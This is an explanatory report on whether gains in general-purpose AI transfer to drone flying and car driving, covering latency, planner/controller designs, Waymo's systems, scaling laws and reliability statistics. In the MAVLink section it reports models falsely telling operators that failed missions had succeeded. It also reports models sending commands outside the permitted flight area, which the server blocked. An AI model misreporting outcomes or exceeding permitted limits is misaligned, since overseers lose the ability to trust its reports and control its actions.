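| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 1.0 s |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 0.8 s |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 0.6 s |

The first four are large commercial models, though Google built Gemini Robotics-ER 2 for use with robots. The number in each of the other names is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.

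Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best at reaching stationary targets but lost its lead when the target moved. Park and colleagues attribute this to latency. The drone flies for at most 2.5 seconds per command, covering up to 3 m, and then waits for the model's next command. Its average speed is therefore at most 0.5 m/s with a 3.5-second delay, and about 0.77 m/s with GPT-5's 1.4-second delay. The outdoor targets moved at 0.3 m/s, so if one were moving directly away, the drone would close the gap more than twice as quickly with the shorter delay.

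Response speed may explain some of the difference in tracking, but not all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slower than Claude Opus 5 but tracked better, and Qwen3.5-27B responded within a second but tracked worse than either. Tracking also requires a model to recognise the target and judge its distance.

### Bigger models and a small trained one

Within the Qwen3.5 family, success rose with size, from 0% at 2 billion parameters to 6% at 4 billion, 21% at 9 billion and 39% at 27 billion. Because these models share a design, comparing them gives better evidence that general capability carries over to flying than comparing models from rival companies.

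But some of that gain has little to do with flying. The 9-billion-parameter model brought the drone within range of the target in 63% of runs, compared with 41% for the 27-billion-parameter model, but it usually failed to report that it had arrived. The larger model's advantage came entirely from recognising arrival and reporting it as the prompt required. A drone that reaches the target and flies on has still failed, but an engineer might be able to fix this with a separate arrival check rather than a bigger model.

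Park and colleagues instead trained Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a small Nvidia model that had never declared arrival, on about 51,000 examples made from public photographs with depth measurements. The examples taught it to judge distance and choose among the four actions, and none came from the simulator or the real drone. Its success rate rose from 0% to 31%. It came within range only slightly more often, in 32.5% of runs, up from 26.2%, so again most of the gain came from declaring arrival.

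The researchers then flew five of the models on a real drone, a small DJI Tello, with five flights for each type of task. The trained model succeeded in 11 of its 20 flights, compared with 9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 6 for Claude Opus 5. Gemini completed all five approaches and four of the five searches, but none of the ten flights with a moving target. The video and command links added delay at every step, which hurt the slower models most.

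One or two flights could have reversed the order of the top two. Of the four large models, the researchers flew only the two slowest, Gemini and Claude, and not GPT-5 or Gemini Robotics-ER 2. The real flights therefore show that a small trained model can match two slow large ones, but not that it would beat a large model that responds quickly. The trained model is a specialised system, so its success is weak evidence about direct control.

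### Commanding drones instead of flying them

DroneCATS also includes tasks for four drones at once. In one arrangement, a single model sees all four camera images and chooses an action for every drone. In the other, the model writes an order for each drone, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it", and a separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 then flies each drone.

Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of these tasks when it flew the drones itself and in 93% when it acted as commander. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 47% to 87% with the same change. Every model did better as a commander except the small trained one, which stayed at 3%. Park and colleagues found that large models took so long to produce four actions at once that the drones moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 under a commander. Smaller models often gave all four drones the same action.

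These comparisons change both the arrangement and the pilots, because a model that commands has four capable pilots to carry out its orders. The comparison is fairer for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which did the flying in both cases, and its success rate rose from 53% to 77%. Commanders also had an overhead map, which raised success on the hardest task from 23% to 57% across three commanders.

That task required the drones to find three signs with numbers on them and then enter the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of attempts, and no other commander managed more than 40%. Whenever those two succeeded, the correct sum appeared in the orders before a drone reached the corridor, whereas other commanders often found the right corridor by luck. With two real drones, Gemini succeeded in five of six attempts, Claude in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. On the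 easiest task, where each drone could read a licence plate by itself, most of the smaller models commanded about as well as the large ones. A more capable general model helped most when the job required planning and combining information, and it needed a quicker model to fly the drones.

### Distance travelled blind

At 0.8 m/s, a slow walk, the car travels about 4 m blind during Astra's typical delay of 4.9 seconds. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it would travel 66 m.

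| System and typical delay | At 0.8 m/s | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in the car, 22.2 s | 18 m | 298 m |
| GPT-6 Astra in the car, 4.9 s | 3.9 m | 66 m |
| GPT-5 on the drone, 1.4 s | 1.1 m | 19 m |
| Fine-tuned Cosmos3-Edge-2B on the drone, 0.6 s | 0.5 m | 8 m |
| A hypothetical system, 0.075 s | 0.06 m | 1 m |

The two studies measured delay differently, so the comparison between car and drone is only rough. In the parking lot, Fable's car rarely travelled the full distance, because the command usually ran out first and the car braked.

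To keep the blind distance to 1 m at 30 mph, the loop from camera to steering can take at most about 75 milliseconds, roughly a 65th of Astra's delay. People don't meet that standard either. A driver needs about a second to react to a surprise, during which the car travels about 13 m at this speed. Drivers compensate by looking ahead, slowing near parked cars and keeping a distance from the car in front. A model could do the same to some extent, and Astra did slow down on its second attempt. But at 30 mph it would need a gap several times longer than a person does, and traffic would seldom allow that.

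Faster computers will reduce the delay, unless developers use the added speed for longer reasoning. Park and colleagues kept reasoning at the lowest setting when models flew the drones, because one long deliberation could cause a drone to lose a moving target.

### Models that can't keep time

A model that responds quickly may still time its actions badly. In Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, language models flew drones through MAVLink, a standard many drones use to receive commands and report their position. The models called functions such as take off, fly to these coordinates and land, while the drone's autopilot kept it stable. This worked well for simple missions. In simulation with one of the two autopilots, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of their trials on six ordinary tasks, such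 as flying a square or returning to the launch point.

In one task, the model had to hover for "about ten seconds" before landing. The median hover over 110 simulated flights was 8.3 seconds, but individual hovers ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 came within two seconds of the target. All 110 flights counted as successes because the scoring covered only the altitude and the landing.

The models mistimed the hover because they had no clock and no command for waiting. They could only let time pass by calling another function, such as a request for the drone's position, so the length of the hover depended on how many calls they made and how long each one took. Some models announced a ten-second wait and sent the landing command in the same message. In four flights on real drones where the prompt simply asked for ten seconds, the hover lasted 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. When the prompt told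 the model to keep checking until the time had passed, all five hovers lasted longer than ten seconds, including one of 41.3 seconds.

The models could therefore follow instructions to wait *at least* a certain time, and they followed all five. But they missed both deadlines in the prompts for real flights. The shortest time from decision to action was about 1.9 seconds on one aircraft and 4.6 seconds on another, so no model could meet a tighter deadline, however well it understood the instruction. In one case, a slow, deliberate model sent the correct command to move about two-thirds of a second after the overheating drone had landed by itself.

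Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add timestamps and a proper wait function, which would fix the hovering. These additions would not help when the deadline is shorter than the model's response time, for example when an excavator operator has to release the stick as the bucket meets a rock.

### A slow planner above a fast controller

The usual remedy for delay is to pair a slow planner, which decides where the machine should go, with a fast controller, which keeps it on course. Some vision-language-action models already use a form of this. Suppose a model driving a car needs five seconds to plan, and a controller corrects the steering 20 times a second. At 30 mph, the car travels 67 m between plans but only 67 cm between corrections. The controller can correct steering errors while they are still small, and the model's delay matters less as long as its plan extends far enough ahead.

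Every experiment so far has used some version of this split, and even direct control left some of the work to other software.

| Arrangement | What the general model decided | What other software did |
|---|---|---|
| DrivingBench | Steering amount, speed and duration | Turned the wheel to the requested angle and held the speed |
| DroneCATS, one drone | A point to fly towards, or a turn | Flew the drone there and kept it stable |
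| DroneCATS, commander | A written order for each drone | A second model chose each move, and flight software carried it out |
| MAVLink study | Which function to call, and when | Flew the drone, and refused commands that broke safety rules |

Ramos Silva and Burke argue that software below the model should handle anything with a deadline, and their long flights support this. In a test with no language model, their server flew a survey for 37.8 minutes, and the program that had started it was disconnected for four of those minutes. When models supervised a long survey, only three of nine trials succeeded. The gap is large, although the surveys weren't identical and each model had only one trial.

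Safety limits also worked better when the server enforced them than when the models did. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers asked models to fly a drone 50 km away, far outside the permitted area. The models declined 48 times. In the other 62 trials they sent the command, and the server blocked it every time.

Dividing the work can also introduce mistakes, because a planner that relies on the controller's reports can pass on their errors. In half of the study's 123 failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In almost half of those cases, it was repeating a false success message from the server.

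The larger difficulty for driving is that the controller must do more than follow a path. If a child runs into the road one second after the model has sent its plan, a controller that only follows the path will drive on. The controller therefore needs its own ability to detect the child and brake, which a general-purpose model that takes five seconds to respond can't provide. Developers have to build that ability separately, perhaps by training a smaller model to copy a large one's judgements and run on board. Under this arrangement, better general AI improves route choice and the handling of unusual situations well before it improves emergency braking.

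### Planned on Earth, driven on Mars

Delay matters much less on Mars. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and then 246 m along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. In *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

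A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. For 28 years, human planners have instead studied the terrain, drawn a route of waypoints and sent the rover the finished plan. The second drive took two and a half hours at an average of less than 3 cm per second. At that speed, the rover would travel about 13 cm in Astra's 4.9 seconds. It could cover 33 m during a twenty-minute signal delay, but the rocks ahead of it would not move in that time.

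According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude examined images taken from orbit, built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. On Mars, an older system called AutoNav acted as the controller, steering around obstacles between the waypoints. AutoNav sees only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead, so Claude served as the planner.

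Before sending anything, the engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for the rover's daily operations. They checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's position at each stage and the hazards it might meet. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. One stretch passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely. JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but that can be true only of the draft.

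The caution was reasonable. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude's plans would contain an error like that, or how often the checks would catch it.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that JPL's engineers expect this method to halve the time spent planning routes. Neither organisation has published a measured comparison with human planners. They also don't say how long the checking took, which affects how much of the planners' time the method would save.

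## How specialised driving systems draw on general AI

Waymo's driverless taxis run a specialised system rather than a general-purpose model. The slow responses of general-purpose models therefore don't rule out gains in general AI carrying over to driving, because developers can use general AI in at least six ways to build such a system.

Developers of specialised driving systems sometimes borrow only a method from general AI and sometimes use a general model. A car can benefit directly from the release of a much better general model only if its developers use such a model somewhere.

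| What developers borrow | How it enters the driving system | Would a better general model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Developers train a transformer, the network design behind language models, on driving data | Only if it has a new design worth copying |
| Scaling behaviour | Developers increase model size, driving data and computing together | No |
| Pretrained weights | Developers continue training a vision-language model (VLM) on driving data | Yes, after retraining |
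| Reasoning in language | The model writes about the scene before it plans a path | Yes, if the words improve the path |
| Simulators | A model that generates video produces road scenes for training and testing | Yes, if the scenes become more realistic |
| Reinforcement learning | The system practises in simulation and earns rewards for driving well | Only if it comes with better training methods |

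### What runs in a Waymo car

*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a driving model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part is an encoder that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data and picks out objects. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained "using Gemini", Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned on its own driving data. That wording could mean either that the vision-language model started from Gemini's weights or that it learned from Gemini's answers. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both parts feeding a third, which produces the driving actions and predicts what other road users will do.

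Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how a vision-language model (VLM) helps the company's cars respond to a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The VLM interprets the officer's signals and passes "hints" to the rest of the driving system. Waymo says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack the necessary spatial awareness. A separate onboard safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

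This is the division between a slow planner and a fast controller, except that the fast part has its own perception. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, used the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why milliseconds matter.

Waymo had earlier tried giving a Gemini-based model more of the driving task. This research model, EMMA, produced the car's future path as text. Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) listed limitations including slow responses, difficulty with long stretches of video and no use of lidar or radar. The current design handles the slow responses and the missing sensors by using the fast encoder for urgent decisions and for lidar and radar data.

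All this comes from Waymo, and its ten lessons include no figure for how much worse the cars would drive without the VLM. The company also has a commercial interest in arguing that lidar, detailed maps and driverless miles are essential, because it has more of these than most rivals. It criticises pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily see why such a network made a decision. But Waymo may differ less from its rivals than this suggests. Understanding AI finds its use of fine-tuned models like Gemini similar to the way Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems.

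### Scaling laws for driving

Developers of language models have found that performance improves predictably as they increase model size, data and computing together. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of driving, using about 447,000 hours of recordings from Waymo cars with human drivers.

The model works much like a language model, but it predicts the next small movement of each of eight road users instead of the next piece of a word. Other software turns camera images into a list of road users with their positions and speeds, along with the road layout and the traffic lights, and the model works from this data rather than the images. It uses five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds.

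The researchers trained 84 models, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, with seven different amounts of computing. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what road users actually did. The lowest loss for a given amount of computing *C* followed a power law plus a constant:

*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *L*∞

Here *a* and *b* are fitted constants, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last. The floor might exist because the data was too limited, the training examples overlapped too much and the list of road users left out too much detail. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is more likely than the floor reflecting how unpredictable people are on the road.

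They also worked out how best to divide extra computing between a bigger model and more data. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to *C*⁰·⁶³ and the best number of training examples in proportion to *C*⁰·⁴⁴. Suppose a developer's best model has 20 million parameters and learned from 100,000 hours of driving. With ten times the computing, the model should grow by a factor of 10⁰·⁶³, or about 4.3, to 85 million parameters. The data should grow by a factor of 10⁰·⁴⁴, or about 2.8, to 275,000 hours if each hour supplies the same number of examples. Although the developer can rent the extra computing, somebody has to drive the extra 175,000 hours to collect the data. The stated uncertainty in the exponent puts the total data requirement between about 240,000 and 316,000 hours.

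Recordings of other people's cars can supply some of the data that driving systems learn from. When researchers removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data, the models still learned to predict it from the behaviour of other road users. Ten miles of observing others helped the models as much as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

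With the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. A smaller model is practical because it can run quickly in a car. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language does, and more spatial reasoning. If they are right, much of the knowledge in large language models may be of little use for driving.

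The researchers then tested the models in closed-loop simulation. They briefly trained each one to follow a route and let it drive for 30 seconds at a time among simulated road users, some of which reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one that was close to the others and made good progress, and followed it for only a tenth of a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

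Failures fell as the computing used in the original training increased. The curve looked like a power law, but the researchers caution that the range of computing was too narrow to establish one. The result is still useful because earlier studies had often found that better predictions on recorded scenes did not improve closed-loop driving. Those studies compared models with different designs, while this one mainly varied the scale.

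Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says its results suggest that more data and computing can improve real-world driving. That is plausible, but the test took place in simulation, and the failures included cases of driving more cautiously than a person would. The study also used no language model and no general pretraining. It supports the idea that a method can carry over from general AI to driving, which could be true even if cars don't benefit when a chatbot gets better at mathematics.

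### Does a better starting model drive better?

Researchers can test premise 3 more directly with pretrained weights, because they can swap one general model for another and leave most of the driving system unchanged. Several have done so in the CARLA driving simulator using Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes, each with a difficult situation such as a car cutting in.

ORION, a vision-language-action model (VLA), succeeded on 54.6% of routes with a language model of 7 billion parameters and on 45.8% with one of 0.5 billion. A bigger language model seems to help, as it did with the drones, but the driving got no worse when Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, removed the language model altogether.

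Gu and colleagues used *distillation*, which means training a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher was the language model in ORION, a driving system. During driving, this model turns information about the scene into a set of numbers rather than text, and another component works out a path from them. Gu and colleagues trained a network of 0.1 billion parameters to produce the same numbers, while also training the system to match recorded paths and avoid collisions. They left ORION's vision components unchanged.

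| System | Size of the language model or its replacement | Routes succeeded | Driving score | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, small | 0.5 billion | 45.8% | 72.9 | not given |
| ORION, large | 7 billion | 54.6% | 77.7 | 806 ms |
| Orion-Lite | 0.1 billion | 55.5% | 80.6 | 267 ms |

The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for offences such as collisions. The student succeeded on only two more of the 220 routes than its teacher, so it is safer to say that it matched the teacher than that it did better. It scored lower for passenger comfort, but it was three times as fast and needed 8 GB of graphics memory, compared with the teacher's 31 GB.

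So a large language model may be useful in training without being in the car. The comparison doesn't show how much the student learned from the language model and how much from the recorded paths. Gu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to ordinary, reactive driving. A student trained on cut-ins and overtaking may not have learned to interpret police officers' hand signals, even if its teacher could.

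Size doesn't determine which company's model drives better either. Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) compares the carmaker's 9-billion-parameter model, built on a VLM, with two of Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models in simulation. Xiaomi's model did better than Alpamayo 1.5 on every measure. Compared with the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, it had fewer close encounters and left the road less often, but made less progress and had lower overall scores.

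Xiaomi also trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on several driving tasks at once, including recognising what matters in a scene and predicting the result of an action. This cut the error in the model's predicted paths by about 54% without adding computation in the car. The improvement came from better use of driving data, while the general model stayed the same. Xiaomi reported these results for its own product and measured the path error on recorded scenes.

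### When words help and when they hurt

Many driving VLAs generate a description of the scene or the intended action before planning a path. If reasoning in language carries over to driving, the car should drive better with this step than when the model plans the path directly.

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BLUE* with SimLingo, a VLA that can drive with or without generating text. They ran it repeatedly in both modes on every Bench2Drive route, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. Generating text clearly improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes (about 32) and clearly worsened it on 23.6% (about 52). It made no clear difference on the rest.

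The text SimLingo wrote must have harmed its driving by leading it to choose worse paths, because delay can't explain the harm. SimLingo took about 1.4 seconds per step when it wrote text, and the simulation ran at only about 4% of real speed, so the traffic was in effect paused while the model computed each step. On a real road, the delay would have been an additional problem.

Ling and colleagues then added a small network, called a gate, that uses the model's internal state at each frame to determine whether writing is worthwhile. They trained it on about 400 other routes by comparing how often the car succeeded in each mode. With the gate, SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, and the delay fell to 0.55 seconds. Choosing the better mode for each whole route in hindsight would have given 78.4%.

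The complexity of the scene was a poor guide to when writing helped. A gate trained on another VLA, CriticVLA, raised SimLingo's success rate only to 71.6%, and SimLingo's gate did not improve CriticVLA's. Ling and colleagues conclude that the value of writing depends more on the model than on the driving situation. If so, a developer who switches to a better general model would have to find out again when it should write.

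Language pretraining may still be useful for driving despite these results. Even when SimLingo writes no text, it plans its path with a network that began as a VLM. The benchmark is also a poor test of Waymo's case for VLMs, which rests on how they handle situations far outside ordinary training data.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that language has much control over these systems. It started VLAs twice from the same scene with conflicting instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", when both were safe. A car that always turns left would follow one of these instructions without understanding either. When the main systems tested in CARLA succeeded with one instruction, they failed with the other 93.2% of the time.

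In simulations built from real roads, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score and scored 97 out of 100 for progress, but it never succeeded with both instructions in a pair. It could evidently drive well in these scenes without the instruction determining where it went. This might not matter much for a taxi that gets its route from navigation software, but it means that a high driving score is poor evidence that a VLA's understanding of language is guiding the car.

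### Practice in simulation

Most driving VLAs learn by imitating recorded drivers, who rarely get into the situations that a model's own mistakes lead to. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward it receives. Developers of language models use this method too, but a car can't safely learn by trial and error in traffic, so it needs a simulator.

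Simulated practice is slow because the model has to drive through every second of it. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sped this up by running 64 copies of the CARLA simulator at once on older graphics processors and the driving model on newer ones. The model was a vision-language-action model that had already learned from recorded driving. In practice runs, it learned to make limited corrections to its planned path, using four sideways shifts and a change of speed. It was rewarded for progress along the route, with deductions for minor faults. Hitting something or running a red light brought a large penalty and ended the run. The model practised for 100 million steps in about six days.

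They tested it on longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with several hazards.

| Starting model | Training | Driving score | Routes succeeded | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | Imitation only | 13.1 | 0% | 20% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation only | 18.4 | 0% | 21% |
| InternVL2-1B | Imitation, then practice | 37.4 | 25% | 42% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation, then practice | 39.9 | 25% | 47% |

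InternVL3 is a newer general-purpose VLM than InternVL2, so the table can be used to compare the effect of a better starting model with the effect of practice. The newer model scored about 5 points higher before practice and 2.5 points higher after it, while practice added 21 to 24 points. During practice, Shi and colleagues kept the VLM's weights fixed and switched off its language output, so the gain from practice did not come from better reasoning in words.

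Practice helped much less on the short routes of Bench2Drive. The best version succeeded on 69.5% of them, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, the InternVL2 model trained only by imitation. Practice in recovering from small errors may help more on long routes because the errors have more time to build up.

Comparing scores across papers is risky. On the longest6 v2 benchmark, Shi and colleagues report that SimLingo had a driving score of 13 and completed 20% of the average route, while Ling and colleagues report a score of 22 and 70% completed. This gap in scores is larger than the benefit of the newer VLM, so other researchers need to confirm that benefit.

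A better general model could also improve the simulator itself. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which generates scenes that respond to actions. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions simulated tornadoes and an encounter with an elephant, which a fleet could hardly record often enough to be useful. Waymo credits this range to Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos.

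The simulator runs before the car sets off, so a large, slow model is much less of a problem there than at the controls. But a realistic image of an elephant helps only if the elephant also moves as a real one would and appears to the car's sensors in the same way. A system trained in a simulation with inaccurate physics may learn the wrong behaviour. Waymo says it drives tens of billions of simulated miles, but it still maintains that nothing can replace driverless experience on real roads.

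### Why driving seemed to lag behind language models

By the end of 2023, language models could pass professional exams, but few people could hail a driverless taxi. Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, found this puzzling. Driving seems much narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so AI should master driving well before it reaches AGI. Bouchard meant driving anywhere and at any time that a typical person could, which no company had achieved. He listed six possible explanations and rated each one.

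| Possible explanation | Bouchard's rating in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Driving needs AGI, or something close to it | Highly plausible |
| AI is improving so steeply that driving will come only shortly before AGI | Moderately plausible |
| Developers lack driving data on the scale of the internet | Fairly implausible |
| Robotics is too hard, or too unimportant, for an otherwise general AI | Highly implausible |
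| Computers in cars are too small for large models | The most plausible objection |
| Cars can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible |

Later evidence suggests that a car's limited computing power mainly constrains general-purpose models. Bouchard wondered why Tesla didn't fill a car's boot with graphics processors. That would add memory but wouldn't necessarily reduce delay, and delay is one of Waymo's reasons for not letting VLMs control the car. The best specialised models in Waymo's scaling study, however, were small, and Orion-Lite matched its teacher model with a small fraction of the parameters. The size of the car's computer therefore helps explain why progress in chatbots didn't carry straight over to cars, but it explains less well why specialised systems took so long.

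Trial and error looks more important than Bouchard's rating suggested. After practising in simulation, the models of Shi and colleagues completed a quarter of long routes, up from none. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why this kind of learning is slower in the real world. A developer has to wait for failures to happen before a system can learn from them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Bouchard countered that Tesla's Autopilot is allowed to make mistakes because a human driver can correct them. But when a driver takes over early, the developer doesn't find out what the system would have done next.

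Bouchard pointed to Tesla's large fleet as a source of data. The scaling study makes the data shortage look more serious, because more data kept helping and driving needed more of it than language did for a model of the same size. The shortage is probably one of rare events, since most recorded driving is uneventful. A fleet can collect millions of hours and still have few examples of a police officer waving cars through a red light.

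Driverless taxis do not seem to need AGI. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles with a specialised system, in cities it has mapped in detail. Driving anywhere a person can may still require broader understanding, and Waymo's use of a vision-language model for unusual scenes is consistent with that.

The explanation based on steep progress is harder to judge until someone achieves driving of that kind. In a comment on Bouchard's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out how much can change in twelve years. Neural networks were still a neglected area of AI research in December 2011. Driving is weak evidence about robotics in general, because a car already has all the hardware it needs to move.

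Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate (produce false output) and that a car has no refresh button to undo a mistake.

### Thirty hours of practice

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train their driving systems on hundreds of thousands of hours or more. Some people take this as a sign that today's AI lacks something basic about how people learn. One online post objected that the comparison leaves out most of the teenager's training, since before their first lesson they have spent almost two decades learning how objects move, how far away things are and what other people are likely to do. On this view, the driving practice is fine-tuning after a very long pretraining.

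Byrnes agreed that the raw comparison is unfair but argued that a fairer one supports the same conclusion. In his version, any existing general-purpose learning algorithm would get the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then thirty hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He said no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

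The post's author accepted that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but doubted that they are very exotic or that they would be easy to use. The author gave a much larger version of EZ-V2, an existing algorithm, a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer, so it wouldn't fit in the car. Byrnes rejected the suggestion that size or cost has been the obstacle.

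If two years means driving around the clock, that is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's practice but about a twenty-fifth of the data in Waymo's scaling study. Even if the author is right, the algorithm would need far less driving than today's systems use but far more than a person needs.

The VLAs in CARLA are a rough version of the experiment Byrnes describes. They begin with general pretraining on images and text, then learn from recordings of an expert driver. Shi and colleagues used about 3.1 million samples at four per second, or roughly 215 hours of driving, which is seven times what the teenager gets. Before they practised by trial and error, the models failed every long route. This supports Byrnes's claim about current methods, although images and text are a poor substitute for eighteen years of moving around in the world.

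That experiment doesn't settle the disagreement about size, because its models had only about a billion parameters and GPT-6 Astra, which finished the parking-lot course, is probably far larger. A better test would give a model of Astra's size the same 215 hours of recordings and run it in a simulator that waits for each command. If it still failed the long routes, the limited size of a car's computer could not explain the failure.

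## From occasional success to rare failure

A car that completed every long route in the simulator might still be unfit to drive unattended. The test that Shi and colleagues used has only 36 routes, and a car that crashed on one drive in fifty would have almost an even chance of completing them all. Premise 4 holds only if gains in general AI make a machine reliable enough to run without a person, which is a much higher standard than succeeding most of the time.

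### What a 50% success rate is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do by themselves, tracks progress in coding by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A model that fails half the time on tasks of that length can still save a programmer a lot of work, because the programmer can run each program against a set of tests, discard it if it fails and ask for another. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one working program 98% of the time.

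Retrying helps less than that in practice. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts could help only with the tasks in the last group. Still, a failure that the tests catch does no damage, because nobody has used the program yet.

A vehicle's commands take effect before anyone checks them, and a car that has turned into oncoming traffic can't undo the turn and try again. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate in the drone simulator, completing 64% of its runs, but a taxi with that record would fail on more than a third of its trips.

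Some software is just as unforgiving. A coding agent that deletes a company's customer records may do permanent harm.

### Failure rates and trip lengths

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate, so that every minute of operation is equally risky, and let *M* be its *mean time between failures*. Divide a run of length *t* into *n* short steps. The chance of failing in any one step is about *t*/(*nM*), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *t*/(*nM*))ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

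*P*(no failure) = exp(−*t*/*M*)

A car with a mean time between failures of 10 hours (600 minutes) has a 96.7% chance of finishing a 20-minute trip without a failure (exp(−20/600)), so it fails on about one trip in 30. A taxi making 20 such trips a day would have a roughly even chance of failing at least once that day.

The 50% horizon is the time *t* at which exp(−*t*/*M*) equals one half, which is *M* × ln 2, or about 0.69*M*. For this car it is 6.9 hours, three times GPT-5's horizon in coding, but the car's 99% horizon is six minutes.

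| Mean time between failures | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | 20-minute trips that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 minutes | 36 seconds | 1 in 3.5 |
| 10 hours | 6.9 hours | 6 minutes | 1 in 30 |
| 1,000 hours | 29 days | 10 hours | 1 in 3,000 |
| 22,000 hours | 1.7 years | 9 days | 1 in 66,000 |

The last row roughly matches the record of ordinary drivers. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's estimate that the average US vehicle travels about 660,000 miles between collisions serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint. At 30 mph, that is 22,000 hours of driving.

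Real failure rates vary with conditions. A car might drive for weeks without trouble and then fail at the same flooded underpass every time it rains. The formula still gives a sensible average for a given mix of roads and weather, but that average will be wrong for anyone whose route includes the underpass.

### How much driving would prove it

A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a serious event could still have a true event rate above zero. With a rate of *r* events per mile, the chance of seeing none is exp(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

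The rule applies to trips as well as miles. A system with a perfect score on the 36 simulated routes could still have a failure rate of up to about 8%, and one with a perfect score on the 160 drone runs could have a rate of up to about 2%.

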